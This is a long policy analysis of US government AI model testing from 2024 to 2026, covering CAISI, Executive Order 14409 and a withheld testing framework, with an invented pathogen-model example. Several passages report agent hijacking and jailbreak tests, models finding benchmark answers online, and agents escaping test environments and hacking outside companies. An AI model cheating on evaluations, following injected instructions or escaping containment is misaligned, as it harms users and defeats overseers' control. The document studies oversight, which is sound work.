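The specialists come through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force, which CAISI chairs. The Biden administration formed it in November 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, though some coverage in 2026 described it as new. Its first members were the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency; the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 it drew on more than ten agencies. Members develop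 tests and carry out attacks on models together, covering subjects from nuclear security to conventional military capabilities. NIST has not published any of the group's assessments.

CAISI is one of several outside testers, and its role is fairly narrow. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists at least nine outside testers for one developer. CAISI covered cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and the related safeguards. Two private groups, METR and Apollo Research, covered the dangers that the plan's testing section leaves out. METR tested whether the model could copy itself or commit sabotage, and Apollo Research looked for covert and deceptive behavior.

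### The agreements of May 2026

In early May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. NIST soon removed the announcement from its website, but part of the text remains in its email bulletin, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

NIST wrote that the new agreements built on earlier partnerships, "which have been renegotiated to reflect" the plan and Lutnick's instructions. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* took this to mean that the three new companies had renegotiated earlier deals. MeriTalk took it to mean that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had been renegotiated. MeriTalk's reading is more likely, because a spokesperson said those two partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according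 to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

The full announcement, which OrangeSlices reposted as *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives the agreements' general terms. As in 2024, they cover joint research and testing before and after release. The agreements allow classified testing and aim for "voluntary product improvements".

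The agreements are not public, so outsiders do not know how long before a release a company must hand over a model, whether it may decline a particular test, or what changed when OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* noted that the administration had not disclosed any controls it might impose after a bad result. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, wrote on LinkedIn that CAISI would have to "define, and publish, what it's testing for", Cybersecurity Dive reported.

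The companies presented the deals as necessary. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that companies could not run national security tests on their own. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced agreements with both CAISI and UK AISI. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance welcomed the news and said that evaluation of frontier models "should be led at the federal level", which fits the industry's opposition to separate state rules.

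The plan probably shaped the wording of these agreements more than their timing. They came more than nine months after it and about a month after Anthropic disclosed Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, which, according to Cybersecurity Dive, led the White House to rethink its hands-off approach. But the plan had kept in place an office that could sign such agreements quickly.

*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* argued against the trend, saying that the market should develop standard tests and that required government tests would slow American developers. Both points are weak against voluntary agreements, because a company that finds a test too slow can release its model anyway, and private testers can carry on as before. They are stronger against the mandatory reviews the White House was considering at the time.

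### What is known of the 40 evaluations

By May 2026 CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", including some on advanced models that had not been released. The phrase follows a sentence about testing before and after release and other research, so it is unclear how many of the evaluations took place before release. NIST did not list the models, the subjects or the results.

Almost none of this testing is public. NIST's list of CAISI publications includes a joint pre-deployment test with the British institute from late 2024, but no separate report on an American model after that year. The two company posts describe some findings from the 2025 work without giving scores for dangerous abilities. CAISI appears to have published no full evaluation of an American frontier model between the plan's release and the June 2026 halt to publication.

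American models do turn up in CAISI's other publications. In a study of cheating, NIST reported that GPT-5 had three times found the answer to a hacking exercise online, and that OpenAI's o3 had done so once. American models also serve as the comparison in CAISI's reports on Chinese ones. Anyone looking for the government's measurements of Mythos Preview will find some in the appendix to NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese competitor. These are some of the scores, in percent:

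| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks on the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive: difficult hacking exercises | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| FrontierScience: science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 83.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 |

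CAISI switched off the American models' filters for these tests but left their trained refusals in place. Mythos Preview was well ahead at building attacks, though GPT-5.5, which is generally available, solved more of the hacking exercises. The appendix has no comparable measure of how much the models help with biological or chemical weapons.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of 2025

On September 30, 2025, ten weeks after the plan came out, CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 models. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called it the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek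 against American frontier models.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

To test hijacking, CAISI put agents in a simulated environment and tried to divert them from their users' tasks with malicious instructions. Agents running on R1-0528, which NIST called DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow those instructions. Some sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away users' passwords. To test jailbreaking, CAISI made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 answered 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

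CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones. On 13 benchmarks, CAISI found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. NIST added that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

This evaluation followed directly from the plan's recommendations on foreign models. Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, told Axios he hoped the evaluation would win more support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

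### Later reports on Chinese models

In December 2025 CAISI published a shorter report on Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released the month before. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* calls the model the most capable Chinese model at its release but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. The report's scores are more mixed. The two models tied at 40% on one hacking benchmark, but on the other Kimi scored 50.5% and V3.1 36.7%. On one mathematics test Kimi narrowly beat GPT-5.

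CAISI tested Kimi for censorship in four languages. In Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party talking points in the test, compared with 7% in English and even less in Spanish and Arabic.

CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which put China about eight months behind, used a more careful method. CAISI borrowed a technique from school testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that turns the difference into a probability. CAISI chose the values of θ and δ that best fitted all the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning.

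On the resulting scale, each 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a gap that multiplies the odds by more than twelve. If V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI estimated the lag from V4 Pro's similarity to GPT-5.

According to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, administration officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause its public reports. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing as far as possible. Budd (2026) argued that CAISI's work on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. By mid-July, CAISI was publishing reports on Chinese models again.

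The first evaluation covered GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI judged it about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025, roughly six months behind, and about as good at hacking as one from February 2026, roughly four months behind. Its security results were much better than DeepSeek's. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. But when CAISI set it ten exercises in building software attacks without stating a malicious purpose, it refused none. It also answered a larger number of sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

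A joint report with UK AISI on Kimi K3 followed within a week. The model succeeded against a simulated corporate network, but the report found that it never gained the ability to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The strongest models did so in 20 on average. By December, NIST's list also included a report on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

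### Objections to method and framing

The DeepSeek evaluation drew the most criticism. One of its harshest critics was Hartford, who makes open models with few restrictions and called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*.

Hartford argued that NIST had mixed up different ways of using DeepSeek. Using the company's app sends data to China, but running a downloaded copy does not. This is correct, and NIST's summary should have separated the two when it cited downloads and national security risks together. But most of the security findings do not depend on where the data goes. An agent that follows a stranger's instructions can leak passwords even when the model runs on a computer in the US. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that CAISI had tested downloaded weights.

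Hartford also noted that the evaluation contained no evidence of backdoors. The plan had named backdoors as a danger to look for, but NIST's summary does not mention a search for them, so the public still does not know whether CAISI checked.

The choice of comparison models matters because most of the American ones were closed commercial products, whose developers spend heavily on safeguards. Hartford complained that CAISI had left out other open models. CAISI did include gpt-oss, which has open weights, but one American open model is little evidence for deciding whether the weaknesses were specific to DeepSeek or common to open models. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, later resisted hijacking fairly well. Jailbreak resistance is also less informative for an open model than for a closed one, because users can remove an open model's safeguards.

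Hartford pointed out that CAISI had not tested American models for an American political bias. CAISI asked both countries' models about Chinese Communist Party narratives, but those questions can detect only the Chinese government's influence. CAISI was following the plan, which on bias covers only Chinese propaganda. The results can help someone choose a model for questions about Taiwan, but they cannot show that American models are neutral.

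Hartford also objected to benchmarks that outsiders cannot check. Private questions keep a test useful for longer, but readers then have to trust CAISI. The later reports gave readers somewhat more reason to trust it. CAISI said it had finalized its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. For GLM-5.2, it used Z.ai's recommended prompt on the mathematics tests, which raised the scores by 5% to 10%.

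Outside evidence also supports the general finding that China is behind. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, Chris McGuire put the American lead at about seven months and quoted DeepSeek's estimate that V4 trailed by "approximately 3 to 6 months". CAISI's estimate of eight months is the highest of the three.

The cost comparison was the weakest part of the 2025 evaluation. It used the prices that developers charge for access to their models. CryptoRank pointed out that DeepSeek's users can run the models on their own computers, and that DeepSeek had cut its prices by more than half with newer models that CAISI did not test. Hartford complained about cost per token, the unit of text by which developers charge. But CAISI compared the cost of reaching similar results, and a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses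 a lot of them. The result soon went out of date, though. In 2026 CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

Much of the suspicion came from how the government presented the findings. Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Listing price and market share alongside hijacking made a security warning look like sales material, because a higher price is not a security risk. The plan made this likely by giving CAISI both security and commercial roles. CAISI's later reports are better evidence of how it handled those roles, and they include results that a sales campaign would have left out, such as V4 Pro's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking.

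### Did any result change or delay a release?

In response to test results, OpenAI fixed the two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic restructured its safeguards. Some of Anthropic's work took place before it released Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, so CAISI and UK AISI probably affected the protections those models had at launch. Neither company mentioned postponing a release. OpenAI wrote that continuing collaborations "can go deeper and yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations". This resembles a security audit more than a decision about whether to release a model.

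No CAISI result is publicly known to have delayed or stopped a release. Almost all of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations are unpublished, so a delay could have happened without outsiders knowing. CAISI has said that some of the models it tested "remain unreleased", but developers test models for months before the models are ready to sell, so this is not evidence of a delay.

The government restricted access to American models twice in 2026. In the spring the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give another 70 organizations access to Mythos Preview, citing national security and a possible shortage of computing power for the government's own use. In June it banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) called "chaotic". No public document ties either decision to a CAISI test, though officials may have seen unreleased results.

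CAISI has even less influence over Chinese releases. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They warned that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks, but Moonshot still released the weights.

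## What happened to the arrangement in 2026?

At the start of 2026, CAISI still had roughly the role the plan gave it. It dealt with developers, tested their models and called in other agencies when a test needed their expertise. Over the next ten months, the White House gave the lead on hacking tests to security agencies, restricted what CAISI could publish and began supervising its staff more closely.

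### Mythos and a director who lasted four days

The change began in April, when Anthropic disclosed how well its Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws. This alarmed officials because, as the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes, a bank or hospital could use such a model to find and patch holes in its own systems, but a criminal could use it to freeze payment networks or shut down hospitals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried especially about the financial sector. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles listened and helped reopen contact with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*.

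Anthropic and the administration had to reopen contact because of a dispute between them. In February the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge concluded that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power.

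The feud may be why CAISI lost a director. Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, took over the center in April and lost the job four days later. In an August letter, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, and he was still asking for the official reason (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

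Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reported that Fall resigned, and ABC News reported the same in November. But Khanna's letter first says that Fall resigned, then cites public reporting that the White House "abruptly ousted" both directors. Resignation has more support, though Fall may have resigned under pressure.

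NIST director Arvind Raman then also became acting head of CAISI, as Mullick (2026) reported in *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief*. CAISI still had no permanent director in November, so it went months without a full-time leader to defend its role while larger agencies argued over who should run the tests.

### Commerce, Treasury and the national cyber director

Commerce Secretary Lutnick had already invited two White House officials in April to help manage CAISI, a senior Commerce official told The Information. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) names them as Michael Kratsios, the science director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

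The security side was also divided. In mid-June Axios reported a deepening clash between Cairncross and Bessent. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. Cairncross and Fall were each holding technical meetings in Washington at the time. David Sacks had stepped down as White House AI adviser in March, and Sriram Krishnan, who had also helped shape the administration's AI policy, was about to leave.

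Sacks still had influence. In May the White House had prepared an executive order on AI security with a voluntary 90-day review period. Trump withdrew it on May 21 over concerns that it would stifle innovation. According to press reports cited by the Brennan Center, Sacks played a key role in the delay and dropped his opposition once officials cut the review period to 30 days.

A reasonable argument for the shorter period is that a company replacing its best model every three months would almost always have a model under review if each review took 90 days. But 30 days is little time to test a complicated system, agree on what the results mean and fix the problems testers find.

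### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump signed the revised order on June 2, 2026. Its first section, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), praises deregulation and then concedes that advanced AI creates "new national security considerations". The rest assigns these tasks:

| Clause | Task | Lead | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Strengthen the cyber defense of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | July 2 |
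| 2(b) | Do the same for military networks | Defense Department (called the Department of War in the order) | July 2 |
| 2(c) | Issue security directives to civilian agencies, and help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for defense | CISA | July 2 |
| 2(d) | Set up a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | July 2 |
| 2(e) | Look for grant money for AI that detects flaws | White House budget office | July 2 |
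| 2(f) | Hire more cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | August 1 |
| 3(a) | Build classified hacking tests and set a threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | August 1 |
| 3(b) | Design a voluntary framework for access to models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | August 1 |
| 4 | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | Attorney General | None |

The National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps protect civilian agencies and services such as power and water.

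The clearinghouse in clause 2(d) is supposed to coordinate the scanning of software for flaws, confirm that the flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. Without coordination, ten organizations using AI to scan the same widely used program may all report the same flaw, or one of them may reveal it before a patch exists. Companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily.

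Section 3 of the order matters most for the plan's testing provisions. The order does not mention CAISI. The three lead agencies must consult the Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST, when they design the tests and the framework.

Under clause 3(a), the agencies develop classified tests of what the order calls "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes "such a determination". Literally, this refers to the threshold, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean that the director also decides which models cross it. Before deciding, the director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, other defense officials. Commerce, which houses CAISI, can comment on how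 the tests work but is not on this list, so it has no guaranteed say in the decision.

Clause 3(b) lets a developer ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners". It can work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

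The 30 days come before the partners get access, which may be well before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to several banks on September 1. It could give the government access on August 2, on August 25, or not at all. The banks would then use the model to look for flaws in their own systems. The order sets no minimum time between the banks' access and public release, so the developer decides how long the banks have.

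The Brennan Center pointed out that the order does not specify what happens if the 30 days run out before the tests are finished, or if the developer and the government still disagree. Because the arrangement is voluntary, the developer can apparently go ahead.

Under clause 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Under section 5, the order creates no rights anyone can enforce in court and depends on money Congress has already provided. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funds for the clearinghouse, and that the order leaves unclear who will supply the resources for the classified tests.

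Three days later Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, on military and intelligence uses of AI. It directed the defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director to help industry secure data centers and advanced AI technology. The plan had recommended that CAISI share the lead on very similar work, but the memorandum gives Commerce no role in it, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary.

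Trump did not revoke the plan's recommendation that CAISI test models, and CAISI kept its own voluntary agreements with developers, including those it had signed in May. Developers therefore had two voluntary routes into government testing. CAISI, a small office, ran one that covered several kinds of danger, while three powerful departments backed the other, which covered only hacking.

### The pathogen model under the order

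Suppose Halden, the invented company whose model gives novices real help with a pathogen, asks the government whether its model is covered. The agencies run their classified hacking tests and find that the model is mediocre at hacking. It falls below the threshold, so the order offers no 30-day access period and no choice of trusted partners. The agencies' answer is correct, but their tests don't measure whether the model could help someone start an epidemic.

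Halden can still take the model to CAISI, whose mission includes biosecurity. The plan had already recommended this route, and the order adds nothing to it.

If Halden's model were also very good at hacking, it would be covered. Clause 3(b) does not limit what the government may test once it has access, so government biologists could examine the model during the same 30 days, unless the framework or Halden's own terms ruled that out. The government would then find the biological danger only because the model was also dangerous at hacking.

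Early access also helps more against software flaws than against biological threats. A bank that learns of a flaw can often patch it within weeks, but nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in 30 days. A similar scheme for biology would need different partners, such as companies that make DNA to order, which could watch for new kinds of suspicious requests. It would probably also need a longer delay before release. These differences are a good reason to write separate rules for biological dangers, but the order contains none.

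### The halt to publication

About a week after Trump signed the order, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments until they had put the order into effect, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026).

Two members of Congress, one from each party, objected. Senator Budd, the Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 30 in a letter that appears in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He warned about unsafe Chinese models and argued that public findings help other researchers build better tests. He praised the NSA's expertise as "world-class" and wanted it to work with CAISI, so he was objecting to the halt in publishing rather than to the NSA's new role.

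Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on August 13. By then CAISI was publishing reports on Chinese models again, but according to press coverage that Khanna cited, the reports left out the models' propaganda and censorship. The plan had specifically recommended publishing results on both. Khanna also raised Kimi K3, a Chinese model that CAISI had tested in July and that had since escaped another tester's environment and reached the open internet. He asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda, and set a September 1 deadline for answers.

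The halt was therefore only partial. NIST lists an assessment of a Chinese model released in August, as well as guidance documents from October and November, but no newer assessment of any model. ABC News's report in November that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research" was too strong.

Secrecy about hacking ability does not fully explain the pattern, because CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 included hacking scores for American models. The censorship results disappeared, even though they seem much less sensitive.

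### How Commerce suspended an American model

On June 12, ten days after Trump had ruled out compulsory licensing under section 3, the Commerce Department used other means to restrict two Anthropic models. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which had surveyed AI developers under Biden, sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national. Fable 5 was the publicly available version of Mythos 5. Axios reported that Lutnick signed the letter and that the dispute ended with Anthropic taking both models down. A ban on foreign users can lead a company to withdraw a model entirely because an online service may have no reliable way to check each customer's nationality.

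The legal basis was the bureau's power to control exports of sensitive technology. Under long-standing export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, so these controls can apply to a service that runs entirely on American computers. Clause 3(c) did not prevent the bureau from using this power. The clause bars anyone from reading section 3 as permission for a licensing system, but it does not remove powers that agencies already had, and section 5 expressly preserves them.

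The Brennan Center wrote that the bureau apparently acted on a tip from another company that foreign adversaries could exploit a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. That company may have been Amazon, since Axios reported that Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Bessent. The agencies had not yet built the classified tests that were supposed to inform such decisions.

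A senior administration official told Axios that Lutnick was "fixing a problem". If foreign attackers could get around the restrictions, a quick suspension was easier to defend than waiting two months for a testing process to be set up. But the government gave only a vague national security reason, so outsiders could not judge how serious the loophole was. Some wondered whether the Pentagon's feud with Anthropic had contributed to the suspension, but the administration's allies denied it.

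Axios thought the controls had effectively created "a licensing regime" that could spread to other companies. If so, it is an awkward one, because export controls govern who may use a model but do not require anyone to test it first. On paper, they also do not restrict American users, including criminals. Commerce might be able to use them against Halden, but only if someone told the government about the pathogen.

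The episode may make companies more willing to cooperate with voluntary testing, because they know the government can act without them. It may also make them share less, for fear that a weakness they report will lead to a ban. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress look at the effect on industry's compliance.

### A seven-page framework that nobody may read

On August 3, a White House official said the administration had finalized the voluntary hacking tests. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official gave no details of how the government would measure a model or report the results. The White House invited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to discuss the tests the next day.

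In the preceding days, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents that supported the case for such tests. One of OpenAI's agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. These incidents showed failures of control as well as hacking skill. Because the White House has not published the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether the tests cover both.

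Tucker (2026) observed in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the process could influence how companies develop AI even while many of its details stayed confidential. More than a month after the announcement, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House still had not released the framework.

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit legal group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request federal records. It sued on September 1. The group also wanted the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the framework, according to its page on the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Its complaint, *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), lists the defendants as Cairncross's office, the White House science office,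 the Treasury and Commerce's export control bureau.

The government quickly handed over 132 pages. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, obtained them from Protect Democracy and found that they revealed the framework only "very partly", as Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four things:

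- the text of the framework;
- the terms on which AI companies join the clearinghouse, now called GOLD EAGLE;
- the documents that identify the trusted partners;
- the records that identify the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse.

On October 30 the government refused to release any of it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index the government supplied of 30 records totaling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. Another is a draft of the executive order from May 24, three days after Trump withdrew the earlier version.

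The government withheld the framework under three of the act's exemptions. Exemption 1 protects classified information, Exemption 3 protects information that another law keeps secret, and Exemption 5 protects privileged material such as internal deliberations and legal advice. The government also said it could not separate out and release any part of the 60 pages, but a judge can still disagree with that or with the use of the exemptions.

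### The September pact, a new name and new bosses

On September 29 Trump hosted AI company leaders at the White House, and chief executives signed a voluntary safety pledge, as Ruiz (2026) reported in *Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence"*. The pledge followed reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, the danger that the plan's testing section leaves out. But Trump's remedy was "tremendous self-policing" by the companies, according to ABC News, and by early November the administration had not explained how it would check whether they kept their promises. The pledge gave CAISI no publicly known role.

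Around the same time, Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the federal government adopted the term even though some experts considered it more aspirational than accurate. By mid-October, CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

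The center's official duties hardly changed. Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, largely repeats Lutnick's 2025 list of tasks with "SI" in place of "AI". Officially, the center still has a wider remit than the agencies in Executive Order 14409.

The change in who supervised the arrangement mattered more. In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) noted that it has no legal authority. Lutnick was not among its four leaders. One of the four, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, also became Trump's AI czar, responsible for coordinating AI policy across the government.

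On October 12 Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices, ABC News reported. It is unclear whether the three officials had formally moved. An informal arrangement is hard to oversee because Congress and the public cannot easily tell who approved a test or held back a result.

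CAISI has kept working on less contested subjects. In October it published guidance with the NSA and CISA on preparing for incidents involving AI systems (NSA, 2026), the sort of cooperation Budd had asked for. The next month, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) cited the AI Action Plan as the mandate for NIST's work on incidents. The plan therefore still guides routine projects, even though the White House no longer follows its design for testing.

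The newest item is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring "uplift", or how much better people perform a task with a model's help than without it. It was published on November 24 and is open for comment until February 22, 2027. A good guide could make studies like the one Halden's biologists ran more reliable, but Halden would still be free to skip the study or ignore its result.

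### Should security agencies run the tests in secret?

The case for keeping the hacking tests themselves secret is strong. Private tasks stay useful for longer, and if the government published the threshold, a developer could aim just below it. A detailed report on which systems a model can break into would help criminals until those systems were patched. Companies may also show more to testers who must protect their trade secrets, as the order requires. The White House has similarly argued that parts of the evaluation legitimately need to be secret, according to TechRadar.

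The NSA is also a sensible choice to judge hacking ability. It knows how skilled attackers work, and it already has the cleared staff and secure computers that CAISI has to borrow. ABC News reported that some people thought moving CAISI's officials closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI could use both, since it has $10 million a year and no permanent director.

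These arguments justify hiding the test questions and the unpatched flaws, but they are much weaker reasons to hide the program's rules. An attacker would learn very little from a company's right to decline a test or appeal a result, or from the qualifications a trusted partner needs. The government could probably have published much of the seven-page framework with the sensitive numbers blacked out. The government also relied on Exemption 5, which suggests that security is not its only reason for withholding the text.

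Secrecy makes favoritism harder to detect. Early access to the best model is commercially valuable, and the Federation of American Scientists said that the order gives no criteria for choosing the partners who receive it. The Brennan Center noted that some developers had made large donations to Trump or to projects linked to him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation. Nobody has shown that donations influenced a test or a choice of partner, but outsiders could not find out if they had.

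Security agencies have weaknesses of their own. The NSA breaks into foreign computers, so it has some interest in leaving useful flaws unpatched. The Brennan Center reported that CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump. As of June, CISA had gone the whole term without a Senate-confirmed leader. The Brennan Center also thought that the Treasury knew banking security well but lacked the expertise to lead the government's response to AI. The Congressional Research Service warned that files containing model details and unpatched flaws would attract hackers.

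Critics of the White House's control over CAISI fear that officials could alter or suppress its findings to please the industry. ABC News contrasted AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash-test cars, publish the data and set national standards. Burns's removal and the halt to publication make the fear reasonable, although no evidence has emerged that anyone changed a test result.

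Mingyan Liu proposed a compromise in the October analysis from the Federation of American Scientists. Liu objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. Under the proposal, research centers that already do classified work for the Defense Department, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would act as third-party assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the qualifications for trusted partners.

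Using outside assessors would take extra time and money, and the 30-day window is already short. Liu thought this was manageable because the centers already have secure facilities and trained staff. The proposal would make the classified process more trustworthy without publishing any test questions. But it keeps the order's focus on hacking, so it still would not cover Halden's model.

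## How much of the evaluation-centered program did the plan keep?

In the invented example, Halden's biologists found a danger that the company was free to ignore under both the plan and Executive Order 14409. From 2023 onward, researchers, companies and governments tried to fix this problem by building a program around AI testing. A developer following the program decides in advance which test results would be alarming and how it will respond to them.

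### Why the program relied on tests

Toby Shevlane and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, made an early case for such tests in *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023). They wanted developers to test whether a model has abilities that could cause extreme harm and whether it is inclined to use them. Developers would use the results to decide whether to continue training, whether to release the model, how tightly to guard it, and what to tell governments and the public.

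In September 2023 the testing group METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that developers write "responsible scaling policies", in which they state which model abilities their present safeguards can handle and commit to stop if a model exceeds those abilities. Anthropic published the first one that month. The policy was modeled on biosafety levels, which require laboratories to use stricter containment for more dangerous organisms. A model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse would move up a level, and Anthropic promised to pause if the company lacked the safeguards and security for that level.

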